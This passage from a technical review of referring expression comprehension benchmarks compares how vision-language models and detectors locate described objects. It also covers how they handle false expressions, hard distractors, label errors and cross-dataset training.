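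Another 8,507 items pair an expression that was true of the original photograph with an altered version of that photograph. Either an image-editing model has repainted an object inside its box, or the whole photograph has been mirrored so that a phrase like "to the left of" becomes false. The 1,555 mirrored photographs isolate the relation best, because every object and every word stays the same.

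If a false expression sounds odd, a system could reject it without looking at the photograph. To prevent this, the team applied a filter from SugarCrepe, an earlier dataset. The filter discards items until text-only models no longer tend to score the true versions higher. The rewriting also helped. A grammar model that never saw the photographs scored the true expression higher 54.63% of the time before rewriting and 50.21% afterwards, which is about chance. Other filters removed edited photographs that looked artificial and kept the ones closest to the original.

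None of these filters checks whether a false expression fits another object. If a man stands on each side of a dog, mirroring the photograph makes "the man to the left of the dog" true of the other man. The published instructions for the human annotators cover only true expressions, so some "false" items may have a valid answer.

### Finding the target when the expression is true

*New Dataset and Methods for Fine-Grained Compositional Referring Expression Comprehension* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to newer models. The table shows how often each model's top box was correct on true expressions. The rows for MM-GDINO-L, MDETR and CogVLM come from the 2024 paper and the others from the extension. The first three models in the table are specialists and the last three are multimodal language models.

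| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-GDINO-L | 85.13% | 43.54% | 42.89% |
| MDETR | 72.43% | 52.79% | 46.92% |
| SimVG | 61.88% | 47.30% | 42.04% |
| CogVLM | 74.59% | 62.49% | 57.11% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 70.91% | 59.67% | 53.08% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 78.24% | 66.13% | 60.72% |

MM-GDINO-L, a version of Grounding DINO, is the best at finding an object by its category. Its score halves at level 2, as we would expect from a detector that finds both cups and picks one at random. CogVLM loses only 12 points, so it must be using the rest of the expression. The 2024 paper concludes that specialists are better at detection and multimodal language models at reasoning. That holds for MM-GDINO-L, but MDETR, a specialist, scored higher at level 2 than the language-model-based Shikra (50.29%) and Lenna (41.92%).

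A high RefCOCO score can be a poor guide to performance on other data. SimVG gets 88.9% on RefCOCOg but 61.88% on the items here that need only the category, so relations can't be its main problem on those items. GQA has far more kinds of object than COCO, and SimVG probably fails to recognise many of them.

Yang, Liu and colleagues noticed that models often box another object mentioned in the expression instead of the target. They had GPT-3.5 extract the target's name and added an instruction to focus on it, which raised accuracy across all three levels from 66.05% to 69.89% for InternVL2.5 and from 73.09% to 75.03% for Qwen2-VL. MM-GDINO-L takes no such instructions, so they ranked its boxes by how well they matched the target's name alone. This improved its accuracy by 2.9 points.

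### Scoring a true and a false expression together

Few of these models ever refuse to answer, so the main score uses their confidence. Each false item is paired with the true item it came from. The model gives boxes for both, and the scorer keeps only the box with the highest confidence:

$$\text{Recall@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{IoU}(b_i, g_i) > 0.5\big]$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *gᵢ* is the target's true box and *bᵢ* is the most confident box from either item in the pair. If *bᵢ* came from the false item, its IoU counts as zero, wherever the box lies. In this invented example, the model gives one box per expression:

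| Pair | Box for the true expression | Confidence, true | Confidence, false | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | yes |
| 2 | right | 0.70 | 0.75 | no |
| 3 | right | 0.90 | 0.50 | yes |
| 4 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.40 | no |

The model finds three of the four targets, so its accuracy on true expressions is 75%, but its Recall@1 is 50%. In general, Recall@1 is the accuracy on true expressions multiplied by the chance that a correct box ranks above the box for the false version. That chance is about half for a model that is unaffected by the altered word, so if such a model finds 70% of the targets, its Recall@1 will be around 35%.

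### Which falsehoods the models notice

The next table gives Recall@1 for several kinds of change, all from the 2025 extension. The first column shows accuracy on all the true expressions, which is roughly the highest Recall@1 a model could reach. The changes in the replacement columns concern the target directly, except where the related object is replaced.

| Model | True expressions | Target replaced | Related object replaced | Attribute replaced | Relation replaced | Objects swapped | Photograph mirrored |
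|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-GDINO-L | 68.32% | 64.23% | 40.26% | 55.76% | 45.74% | 53.02% | 45.21% |
| MDETR | 64.80% | 52.89% | 36.09% | 50.47% | 42.48% | 45.89% | 44.29% |
| CogVLM | 69.46% | 53.34% | 44.02% | 51.24% | 41.22% | 47.69% | 43.74% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 66.05% | 38.55% | 36.16% | 41.84% | 40.92% | 39.40% | 42.08% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.09% | 60.63% | 45.62% | 59.59% | 49.18% | 49.13% | 61.88% |

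When the expression names a target that isn't in the photograph, MM-GDINO-L scores close to its maximum. When only the relation is false, its score drops to 45.74%, about a third of the way from indifference to the maximum. MDETR, CogVLM and Qwen2-VL also score 10 to 12 points lower on replaced relations than on replaced targets.

The columns aren't quite comparable, because each is based on different true expressions. Expressions that mention a relation may be harder to begin with, which would lower Recall@1 even for a model that noticed every falsehood. Neither paper reports accuracy on the true expressions used for each column.

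The 2024 paper's second measure, AUROC, avoids this problem because it ignores whether the boxes are correct. It is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, so 50 means confidence doesn't help tell them apart. For the ten models tested without extra training, AUROC ranged from 52 to 76 when the target was replaced and from 48 to 57 when a relation was replaced. For mirrored photographs, it ranged from 47 to 55 except for CogCom, which scored 33, meaning it tended to be more confident about the mirrored photographs than the originals. Mirroring gives no obvious reason for that, so something other than the content probably affected its confidence.

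A replaced related object is as hard for models to notice as a replaced relation. When the related object is replaced, as in "the cup on the piano" for a cup on a table, MM-GDINO-L's AUROC is 49.93, about chance, so its confidence doesn't indicate whether the photograph contains a piano. A model that doesn't check for the related object can't check the relation to it. This fits the earlier finding that CMN rarely located the related object in RefCOCOg.

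Qwen2-VL-7B is an exception on mirrored photographs, where it scores 61.88%. That is at least 16 points above the other models in the table and not far below its 73.09% on true expressions. This is the best sign in either paper that a model uses a relation, at least the one between left and right. But Qwen2-VL-7B scores only 49.18% when the text is changed instead of the photograph, and the relations replaced in the text are more varied.

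### When a model always draws a box

These results might reflect how the models were trained more than how well they understand relations. Most REC training data, including the whole RefCOCO family, contains no false expressions. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (Yang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) points out that a random box will sometimes overlap the target, whereas "none" is always wrong, so training pushes the model to draw a box regardless of the text. A model might therefore detect that the cup isn't under the table and still box it.

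Refusal rates support this objection. *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 201 descriptions with subtle errors in an object's appearance, parts, text or state. Most of the models refused none of them, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused 7%. Qwen3-VL-235B refused none of the descriptions that got the appearance wrong. When the description was true and appearance set the target apart, it found the right object 71.2% of the time, so it can evidently see the details that make the other descriptions false.

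In one of its reasoning traces, the description is of a child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the only similar child wears short sleeves and blue shorts. In one attempt, the model lists the mismatches and answers that there is no such child. In another, it lists the same mismatches, reasons that the description might contain an error, and boxes the child. A person asked to point out the child might well do the same, because everyday descriptions contain mistakes.

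Refusal also varies widely between tests. Yang, Ling and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 5.3% of FineCops-Ref's false items, Qwen3-VL-4B 58.3% and Qwen3-VL-235B 51.6%. Both Qwen3-VL models refused nothing in GroundingME, which uses longer descriptions and a different prompt. None of these figures measures refusal of false relations specifically, because Yang, Ling and colleagues give no breakdown by type of falsehood and GroundingME's refusal items contain no false relations. The Reject category of *RefBench-PRO* (2025) is also about false attributes.

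*Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes another weakness of counting refusals. A model that draws one low-confidence box for a false expression gets the same zero as a model that draws several confident ones. The paper's dataset, OpenRef, includes false expressions with a changed colour, direction or noun, and scores models on them by the confidence of the unwanted boxes.

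Another way around the problem is to ask a question that needs no box. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *KnowDR-REC*, using expressions that identify people by facts about them, such as the country whose flag they carried at the Olympics. They changed one element of the fact (a person or thing, a relation, or a date) and also paired some expressions with unrelated photographs. When asked for a box, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew one for 97.1% of the false items. When asked whether the person described was in the photograph, it answered correctly for 79.4% of an even mix of true and false items. So a model can identify an expression as false when asked directly and still draw a box for it.

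Most of the other models did little better than chance even on the yes/no question, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 54.8%. It also boxed the person the true version described for 61.9% of the false expressions, against 71.0% of the true ones. But a photograph can't show these relations, so we can't tell from this result whether a model can distinguish "on" from "under". *FINER* (2026), which also uses questions instead of box requests, has examples with visible relations. In one, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 both accept the false phrase "hiding behind the football".

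Recall@1 does not require refusals, so it partly avoids the objection. Its weak point is that it measures the confidence of multimodal language models by the probability they assign to the coordinates they write. This may reflect how sure a model is of the cup's edges more than whether the expression is true.

A result from Yang, Liu and colleagues suggests the measure is too harsh. They gave InternVL2.5 a set of candidate boxes labelled with letters, plus a "None" option, so that it only had to choose a letter. Without training for this format, it chose "None" for only 11.8% of the false items. But its Recall@1 on false expressions rose from 39.58% to 54.91%, more than its extra refusals and its better accuracy on true expressions would explain. Its choice of letter seems to carry information about falsehoods that the coordinates it predicted did not.

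### False relations compared with false objects

The confidence of MM-GDINO-L, MDETR, CogVLM and Qwen2-VL drops when the target is missing but barely changes when a relation is false. Training a model always to draw a box can't fully explain this difference, because it should affect both cases equally. AUROC falls from 66.73 with a replaced target to 51.93 with a replaced relation for MM-GDINO-L, and from 60.60 to 51.95 for CogVLM.

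Comparing replaced targets with replaced relations is uninformative for InternVL2.5, which scored 38.55% on the former and 40.92% on the latter. If its confidence doesn't change when the target is missing, the lack of change when a relation is false isn't evidence of a problem with relations. The same is true of the older Ferret-13B, whose AUROC was 52.44 for replaced targets and 50.17 for replaced relations.

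Even for the other four models, a smaller reaction to changed relations doesn't necessarily mean they ignore relations. Replacing "cup" with "dog" is a bigger change than replacing "on" with "under", and a model that handles relations unreliably would react a little less to the new preposition. MM-GDINO-L's failure to use relations comes from its design as well as its training data. It scores each box by how well it matches the words of the expression and keeps the best match, so a box that closely matches "cup" can score high whatever the preposition.

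Training on false expressions helps. A small version of MM-GDINO improved from 34.69% to 62.79% on replaced relations after training on FineCops-Ref's true and false items. Its original score therefore reflected what it had learned, not a fixed limit on what such a detector can learn.

### Models trained to judge the relation

The most direct reply to the objection is a test in which models train on false relations and judge whether the expression fits before drawing any box. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) built such a test, GITM-MR, from Ref-Reasoning in *Grounded Image Text Matching with Mismatched Relation Reasoning*. They replaced each of 27 common relations with one that occurs in similar contexts but has a different meaning. Annotators removed test items in which the new relation happened to be true. FineCops-Ref doesn't describe a check like this for its false items. The test set is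 balanced between true and false, so guessing gives 50%.

The model first decides whether the expression fits the photograph. If it does, the model draws a box around the target, and if not, it picks out the false relation. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on 5% to 10% of the million training expressions, using only the shorter ones, to test how well the models learn from limited data and handle longer text. The table gives accuracy on the first decision for models trained on the wider range of lengths, up to 15 words.

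| Model | Full test | Expressions as short as in training | Longer expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCL | 52.77% | 53.11% | 52.70% |
| FIBER | 52.31% | 59.04% | 50.88% |
| FGVE | 54.30% | 58.37% | 53.43% |
| UNITER | 61.93% | 71.29% | 59.94% |
| RCRN | 66.59% | 71.85% | 65.47% |

Three of the four existing models scored within five points of chance on the full test, although they had trained on tens of thousands of expressions to make this decision. RCRN, which Wu and colleagues designed, follows a parse of the sentence and checks each relation against pairs of objects. It beats UNITER by 0.5 points on short expressions and 5.5 points on long ones, so checking relations explicitly mainly helps when an expression combines several.

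These models had no prior tendency to draw boxes, yet they still had difficulty recognising false relations. But the training sets were deliberately small, and most of the test expressions were longer than any the models had trained on. UNITER scored 71% on short expressions, so a model can learn some of the skill from such data. The models are also small and predate the widespread use of multimodal language models. Qwen3-VL now rejects more than half of FineCops-Ref's false items without special training, and a breakdown by type of falsehood would show whether those include false relations.

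## Photographs with several near-matching objects: tests of current models

Photographs with near-matching objects can test a model without requiring it to say that nothing matches. If one brown dog is under a chair and another is beside it, "the brown dog under the chair" fully describes the first dog. The second is a hard distractor because it fits only part of the expression. The model only has to choose between the two dogs.

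### Scores near the ceiling

The RefCOCO family leaves little room to measure improvement. In *GroundingPI* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max gets 95.1% on RefCOCO, 91.8% on RefCOCO+ and 92.8% on RefCOCOg, and GPT-6 Astra gets 93.6%, 90.5% and 87.2%. These are F1 scores at IoU 0.5, which equal accuracy when a model draws one box per expression. Even the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-2B gets 88.3% on RefCOCO.

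Labeling errors in the test data limit what can be concluded from the last few points of accuracy. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) checked the validation and test items by hand in *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*. They found errors in 14% of the items in RefCOCO, 24% in RefCOCO+ and 5% in RefCOCOg. The errors include typos, expressions that don't match the marked object, and badly drawn boxes.

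If nobody could answer the faulty items, the highest possible score on RefCOCO would be 86%, so models evidently get many of them right. Comparing scores before and after cleaning shows how many. If *e* is the share of faulty items, *a* the accuracy on all items and *a*₍clean₎ the accuracy on the rest, then

$$a_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{a - (1-e)\,a_{\text{clean}}}{e}$$

CogVLM-Grounding got 92.44% on all RefCOCO items and 94.58% on the clean ones, which implies about 79% on the faulty ones. The same calculation gives 80% for RefCOCO+ and 56% for RefCOCOg. Many of the annotation errors, such as typos, are therefore harmless. But the faulty items account for 38% of this model's mistakes on RefCOCO and 43% on RefCOCO+, so a gap of a point or two between top models may only reflect how they handle bad labels.

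Chen, Wei and colleagues compared five models before and after label errors were cleaned from the datasets. Cleaning raised scores by only 1.6 to 3.1 points and didn't change the models' ranking on any dataset, so label errors hadn't hidden a large difference between these models.

### Why longer phrases can be easier

Chen, Wei and colleagues also built Ref-L4, a benchmark with much longer expressions, averaging 24.2 words, that GPT-4V wrote and people corrected. One describes an eraser by its colour, its shape, the bear on it, the word printed on it, its plastic cover and its place in the photograph, and any one of these details might be enough to find it. In 2024 the best of 24 models scored 81.7% on Ref-L4. *ReferFlow* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reported 90.2% for Qwen3.5-27B, almost the same as the model's 90.6% on RefCOCOg.

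The "grounding shortcut" that Dong and colleagues describe has the same effect within the RefCOCO family, where the accuracy of a Qwen model fell as the number of distractors grew but could rise with the length of the expression. A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model understands each descriptor with probability *p*, and an expression has two. If either one is enough to find the target, the model needs to understand only one of them. If both are necessary, it needs both:

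$$P(\text{either is enough}) = 1-(1-p)^2 \qquad\qquad P(\text{both are needed}) = p^2$$

With *p* = 0.76, the first probability is 94% and the second is 58%. A model can therefore score in the nineties on redundant phrases and in the fifties on phrases without redundancy, even if it understands descriptors equally well in both. The calculation ignores lucky guesses and treats mistakes as independent, so it is only a rough guide.

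### Writing phrases that are just sufficient

Dong and colleagues designed Ref-Adv 2026 so that every descriptor would be needed to identify the target. They took photographs from COCO and OpenImages, a larger Google collection, and kept those with at least three objects of the target's category. They first asked GPT-4o to write the expressions in one step, but it added too many redundant descriptors, so they split the work into two steps.

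GPT-4o first receives the photograph with a number on each object of the category and picks the two that look most alike. It lists two features that separate this pair from the other objects, and four that separate the two from each other. It then writes an expression that uses one feature of each kind. For example, if a photograph shows five dogs, with two on a rug and only one of those two wearing a collar, the expression could be "the dog on the rug that isn't wearing a collar". The other dog on the rug is the hard distractor.

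Three annotators then check each expression. They first try to find the target, then see the correct box and can reconsider. Each judges whether the expression is correct and unambiguous and whether the photograph has a hard distractor. An expression stays only if all three answer yes to both questions, and 18.7% of those GPT-4o wrote did. The final dataset has 5,000 targets in 2,833 photographs. GPT-4o wrote about 4,000 of the expressions and people wrote the rest. The expressions average 11.5 words, and 21% contain an explicit negation.

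Ref-Adv 2026 has an average of 4.01 distractors, almost the same as RefCOCO's 3.99. Unlike RefCOCO, it has at least two distractors in every photograph, and at least one of them closely resembles the target.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that both features are necessary. If only one of the five dogs has no collar, "on the rug" is redundant. GPT-4o's instructions also allow it to state the same difference twice, as in "the one sitting rather than standing". The annotators check for a hard distractor, but not whether a shorter phrase would be enough.

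### Replacing, scrambling and deleting words

Dong and colleagues compared Ref-Adv 2026 with the RefCOCO family by testing two multimodal language models, without retraining, on altered expressions. They replaced the whole expression with "the one", shuffled its words, or had a language model remove one descriptor and rewrite the rest. The table shows Acc@0.5.

| Model and dataset | Normal text | "the one" | Words scrambled | One descriptor removed |
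|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, RefCOCO | 92.7% | 35.1% | 82.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, RefCOCO+ | 88.9% | 39.4% | 78.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, RefCOCOg | 89.9% | 38.3% | 75.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Ref-Adv 2026 | 58.3% | 21.4% | 41.5% | 51.9% |
| InternVL-3-14B, RefCOCO | 92.0% | 35.9% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| InternVL-3-14B, RefCOCO+ | 87.6% | 38.0% | 81.0% | 82.4% |
| InternVL-3-14B, RefCOCOg | 88.5% | 38.2% | 74.9% | 83.8% |
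| InternVL-3-14B, Ref-Adv 2026 | 52.3% | 22.8% | 38.6% | 45.2% |

With normal text, Qwen falls from 92.7% on RefCOCO to 58.3% on Ref-Adv 2026. When "the one" replaces the expression, both models find the target in 35% to 39% of the RefCOCO family's items, close to the 41% that Cirik and colleagues' image-only model got on RefCOCOg in 2018, but in only 21% to 23% of Ref-Adv 2026's. This drop could come from Ref-Adv 2026 having more objects of the target's category in each image, with no change in which kinds of object become targets, though Dong and colleagues conclude that their dataset suffers less from bias. A system that guessed among objects of the right category would be right about 40% of the time on RefCOCOg and perhaps 20% to 25% on Ref-Adv 2026, which are roughly the scores the models got.

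Scrambling gives a less clear result because the comparison depends on how one measures the drop. InternVL loses about the same number of points on RefCOCOg (13.6) and Ref-Adv 2026 (13.7), but it had far fewer correct answers to lose on Ref-Adv 2026. One can instead divide the drop by the normal score, or by the part of the score that the text contributes, which is the normal score minus the score with "the one".

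| Drop from scrambling | Points | Share of the normal score | Share of what the text contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, RefCOCO | 9.9 | 11% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, RefCOCOg | 14.6 | 16% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Ref-Adv 2026 | 16.8 | 29% | 46% |
| InternVL-3-14B, RefCOCO | 7.3 | 8% | 13% |
| InternVL-3-14B, RefCOCOg | 13.6 | 15% | 27% |
| InternVL-3-14B, Ref-Adv 2026 | 13.7 | 26% | 46% |

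The last column is the fairest comparison, since neither model can lose the points it gets without useful text. By that measure, scrambling removes nearly half of what the expression contributes on Ref-Adv 2026 and just over a quarter on RefCOCOg, so word order matters more in the new dataset. Some of the difference comes from length, as scrambling three words does less damage than scrambling eleven. Negation adds to the difference because a scrambled phrase no longer shows which word "not" applies to.

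### Are the phrases really minimal?

Removing a descriptor lowers Qwen's accuracy by 6.4 points on Ref-Adv 2026 and 4.6 points on RefCOCOg, or 17% and 9% of what the text contributes. The larger drop on Ref-Adv is expected, but both drops are surprisingly small. If every descriptor were necessary, removing one would leave at least two objects that fit, and a system that chose between them at random would be right at most half the time. Qwen still finds 51.9% of the targets on Ref-Adv, even though it finds only 58.3% with the full text, so many of the shortened phrases must still identify the target.

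Redundant phrases, such as "sitting rather than standing", could explain this, but so could weaknesses in the test. Most RefCOCO phrases have room for only one descriptor, and without it "giraffe on left" becomes just "giraffe". Yet Qwen loses only 4.7 points on RefCOCO, probably because the language model that removed the descriptors often removed something unimportant or had nothing to remove from phrases like "lady". The test therefore can't show how many of the phrases in Ref-Adv 2026 are minimal.

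The 58.3% is also Qwen's score when prompted to reason step by step. Without that instruction, it scores 54.1%. Dong and colleagues don't say which prompt they used for the altered expressions. If they used the one without the instruction, the drop from removing a descriptor shrinks to 2.2 points.

### Size, thinking and human accuracy

Only Ref-Adv-s, a subset of 1,142 items, is public. Negated expressions make up 40% of it, a higher share than in the full set. The table shows Acc@0.5 on this subset for Qwen3-VL models of different sizes. The instruct versions answer directly unless the prompt asks them to reason first. The thinking versions were trained to write out long reasoning before they answer.

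| Parameters | Instruct | Instruct, asked to reason first | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 23.5% | 25.2% | 44.4% |
| 4 billion | 41.9% | 42.5% | 57.6% |
| 8 billion | 47.2% | 52.3% | 59.5% |
| 32 billion | 53.4% | 59.0% | 65.6% |
| 235 billion | 57.3% | 59.3% | 67.1% |

Thinking versions of the models, which reason before answering, score 10 to 21 points higher than the plain instruct versions, and the thinking model with 4 billion parameters matches the instruct model with 235 billion. Size matters much less among large models that reason first. The newer Qwen3.5 models always reason before answering, and they get 67.3% with 27 billion parameters and 68.0% with 397 billion. That difference is about eight items and could easily be due to chance.

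Results on the subset differ from those on the full dataset, although Dong and colleagues describe the trends as consistent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 49.3% on the full dataset and 39.3% on the subset, whereas the 72B version gets 54% on both. Asking the 72B model to reason first raises its score by 4.2 points on the full dataset but lowers it by 1.6 on the subset. On the full dataset, its accuracy on photographs with seven or more distractors is 0.5 points below its average, compared with 12.9 points below on the subset. The subset results are better evidence because other researchers can repeat them, although repeated runs vary somewhat. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, measured Qwen3.5-27B at 64.3%, three points below the published score.

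A low score means little unless people do well on the same items. The paper gives no human accuracy, but Dong and colleagues' project page lists two scores for human experts, 90.3% ("High") and 80.6% ("Medium"), on a random subset of unstated size. The best Qwen3.5 model is therefore about 13 to 22 points below people, a much smaller gap than its distance from 100%. Some of the human errors may come from the checking procedure, because an annotator who first picked the wrong object could still approve the item after seeing the correct box, so some items that people easily get wrong may have stayed in.

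### Trouble seeing or trouble understanding

Differences in the photographs could also explain the fall from 92.7% to 58.3%. The smallest targets in Ref-Adv 2026 are about 30 pixels across, compared with 105 in RefCOCO, and a box that small fails the IoU test if it is only 10 pixels off to one side. On Ref-L4, ONE-PEACE, a model from 2023, found 83% of the medium-sized targets and 22% of those under 128 pixels. Qwen-VL-Chat found 80% and 48%, and CogVLM-Grounding found 86% and 75%. Chen, Wei and colleagues also found that the best models did worse on photographs from outside COCO, which Ref-Adv 2026 includes, and worse still on objects of categories that COCO lacks. Dong and colleagues don't report accuracy by target size, so it is unclear how much of the fall these differences explain.

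Other results suggest that choosing the right object is a large part of the difficulty. GPT-4o is bad at writing coordinates, so Dong and colleagues let it choose among numbered regions that a separate program had drawn on the photograph. It still scored only 52.3% answering directly and 63.7% reasoning first. The second score was the highest of any model on the full dataset, but GPT-4o had written most of the expressions, which may have helped it.

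The gains from thinking also seem to come from choosing the right object more often. Of the targets that the instruct version of Qwen3-VL-4B finds at IoU 0.5, 49% also pass the stricter threshold of 0.9, compared with 48% for the thinking version. The thinking version's boxes are no tighter, but more of them are on the right object. Thinking models were trained differently, though, so they may also see details better.

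Negation doesn't explain the low scores. Qwen3.6-35B gets 57.5% on the negated items of Ref-Adv-s and 48.7% on the others, using Sato and colleagues' measure, which averages accuracy over the thresholds 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The negated items may be easier because GPT-4o used negation mostly when the two objects differed in an obvious way.

None of these results separates relations from other features. The features that GPT-4o lists can be colours, postures, positions or links to other objects, and Dong and colleagues don't sort the items by kind of feature. Ref-Adv 2026 therefore shows that models have trouble when they must check several details at once, but not whether relations cause more trouble than colours do.

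### Six kinds of expression in RefBench-PRO

*RefBench-PRO*, from December 2025, separates expressions into six types, with 1,000 items for each. Its photographs contain more than 1,000 kinds of object. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the expressions and ten annotators corrected them. The "relation" type covers only comparisons of properties, while spatial relations to other objects come under "position". The accuracies in the table, except those for "reject", are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, so they are lower than Acc@0.5 would be.

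| Type | What identifies the target | Average target size, share of photograph | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | a visible property, such as colour or material | 10.8% | 76.6% | 68.6% | 47.5% |
| Position | its place relative to an object of another category | 8.3% | 76.1% | 69.1% | 43.3% |
| Interaction | its place among objects of its own category, such as third from the left | 9.4% | 67.3% | 69.4% | 31.8% |
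| Relation | a comparison with another object, such as having the same colour | 6.2% | 68.9% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Commonsense | its purpose, such as something to cut with | 6.1% | 68.3% | 64.8% | 30.3% |
| Reject | nothing, because one detail is false | none | 15.8% | 23.6% | 0.1% |

The "position" items come closest to testing relations that are needed to identify the target. Each photograph has to contain several objects of the target's category, and the model that wrote the expressions was told to make them ambiguous without the spatial clue. Both Qwen models do as well on these items as on attributes. Modern multimodal language models therefore seem to handle simple spatial relations about as well as colours and materials, at least on large, clear photographs. But a Qwen model wrote and screened the expressions, so these may be relations that Qwen models find easy to recognise.

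*RefBench-PRO* groups "relation" and "commonsense" expressions as compositional reasoning. Average accuracy across models is about six points lower on these two types than on the first three. Their targets are also smaller, covering about 6% of the photograph, compared with 8% to 11% for the others. In a separate analysis of the first three types, average accuracy fell by about 26% from the largest targets to the smallest, by 21% as the number of distractors increased, and by 11% as expressions mentioned more intermediate objects. Target size could therefore account for the whole six-point gap.

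Thinking helped on these two types too, but unevenly. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on "relation" items by 1.5 points and GLM-4.1V's by 10.9.

Some of the scores are implausibly low. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 9.6% over the first five types, but scored 59.1% at IoU 0.5 on Ref-Adv 2026. Mismatched coordinates could be the cause, as with Qwen3-VL-235B on 3D FORCE-REF. Scores also sometimes differ between papers. Rex-Thinker, a specialised grounding model, gets 63.6% in the original paper and 44.0% in Gao and colleagues' table, where the benchmark seems to appear under the name PR-Bench.

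### Results from late 2026

Gao and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on RefCOCO and Ref-Adv 2026. The next table shows seven of them. The last row shows their own model, which they trained to locate intermediate objects before the target. The Ref-Adv scores appear to come from the public subset.

| Model | Parameters | RefCOCO | RefCOCOg | Ref-L4 | Ref-Adv 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 9 billion | 88.1% | 88.7% | 72.7% | 58.0% |
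| Qwen3.5 | 4 billion | 90.1% | 88.4% | 88.7% | 59.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 8 billion | 91.9% | 89.5% | 80.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 92.5% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 66.7% |
| Youtu-VL | 4 billion | 93.2% | 92.6% | 83.3% | 48.5% |
| WeDetect-Ref | 2 billion | 94.2% | 92.1% | 93.9% | 52.5% |
| ReferFlow | 2 billion | 94.6% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 67.7% |

WeDetect-Ref and ReferFlow are 0.4 points apart on RefCOCO but 15 points apart on Ref-Adv 2026. Eight of the 14 models exceed 90% on RefCOCO. Their scores there are within five points of one another, but they range from 48.5% to 67.7% on Ref-Adv 2026. The models' order is still somewhat similar on the two tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 across all 14, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no connection. ReferFlow matches Qwen3.5-397B's 68.0% on Ref-Adv 2026 with a two-hundredth of the parameters, so suitable training can make up for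 size on this test.

Specialist detectors do much worse. Grounding DINO averages 86.6% on the RefCOCO family in *RefBench-PRO*, but Sato and colleagues list it at 19.7% on Ref-Adv-s. Given the number of distractors in that subset, a system that knew only the target's category and guessed would be right 19% to 27% of the time. So a detector that does well on RefCOCO can do no better than guessing when the distractors closely resemble the target. The two papers may have used different versions of the detector, but that is unlikely to explain a 67-point gap.

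Sato and colleagues also tested whether models make the same mistakes. They combined Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and Nemotron by keeping the region that most of the models chose. The three scored 65.1%, 64.7% and 51.5% alone on Ref-Adv-s, and 69.8% together. None of the three found the target in 72% of the remaining failures, or about 22% of all items. With another trio of models, the answer was right 85% of the time when all three agreed, 60% when two did and 31% when none did. When three models from different developers agree on an object and the answer key gives a different one, they may have chosen the same hard distractor, or the key may be wrong. Even the better group of human experts missed about 10% of the items they tried.

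These papers test only open-weight models on Ref-Adv 2026, so they don't show how GPT-6 Astra or other leading closed models would do. Gao and colleagues tested two strong closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on their own new benchmark, which breaks a complex expression into steps and asks for the objects at each one. In one group of items, each step finds an object through its relation to an earlier one, for example a table and then the cup on it. GPT-5.6 Sol found the final target in 37.8% of these sequences but got every step right in only 24.0%. In more than a third of its successes, it had missed an earlier object or drawn its box badly. CMN had a more extreme gap in 2018, when it found most of the targets in RefCOCOg but few of the related objects.

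## Training on one dataset and testing on another

The most direct way to find out what a dataset teaches is to train a model on it and test the model on another dataset. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of MattNet on RefCOCO and another on Cops-Ref, whose expressions a program composed from scene graphs. They tested both copies on Cops-Ref in the given-box setting.

| Photographs added to the target's own | Trained on Cops-Ref | Trained on RefCOCO | Second score as a share of the first |
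|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 42.4% | 54% |
| Without the target's category (DiffCat) | 69.1% | 22.7% | 33% |
| With the target's category (Cat) | 45.2% | 17.0% | 38% |
| With the same category and attributes (Cat&attr) | 42.5% | 16.7% | 39% |
| With the same objects in other relations (Cat&cat) | 45.8% | 18.9% | 41% |
| All twelve | 26.3% | 8.7% | 33% |

The RefCOCO model does badly throughout, scoring 42.4% even with only the target's photograph. A simpler network given no text got 27.1%. The amount of data can't explain the low scores, since both training sets have about 120,000 expressions.

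The RefCOCO model's biggest problem, though, seems to be recognising what kind of object an expression names, rather than understanding relations. A model that knows the word "cat" can reject a photograph without cats, even if it doesn't understand the rest of the expression. Yet adding three such photographs lowers the Cops-Ref model's score by 9 points and the RefCOCO model's by 20, nearly half its score. When the added photographs do contain cats, the RefCOCO model's score falls only 6 points further. It scores slightly higher on Cat&cat, where only the relations have to differ, than on Cat.

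### Nouns, phrasing and photographs

That is unsurprising, because Cops-Ref has 508 object categories and RefCOCO has 80. Chen and colleagues note that the gap is smaller than it looks because the two datasets define categories at different levels of detail, but RefCOCO has no targets such as trees, shirts or mats. MattNet also started with no information about which words are similar, so it can't interpret a noun that never occurs in RefCOCO. Familiar nouns can mislead it too. RefCOCO players mention a shirt to identify a person, so a model trained on their expressions may respond to "the shirt" by picking the person wearing it.

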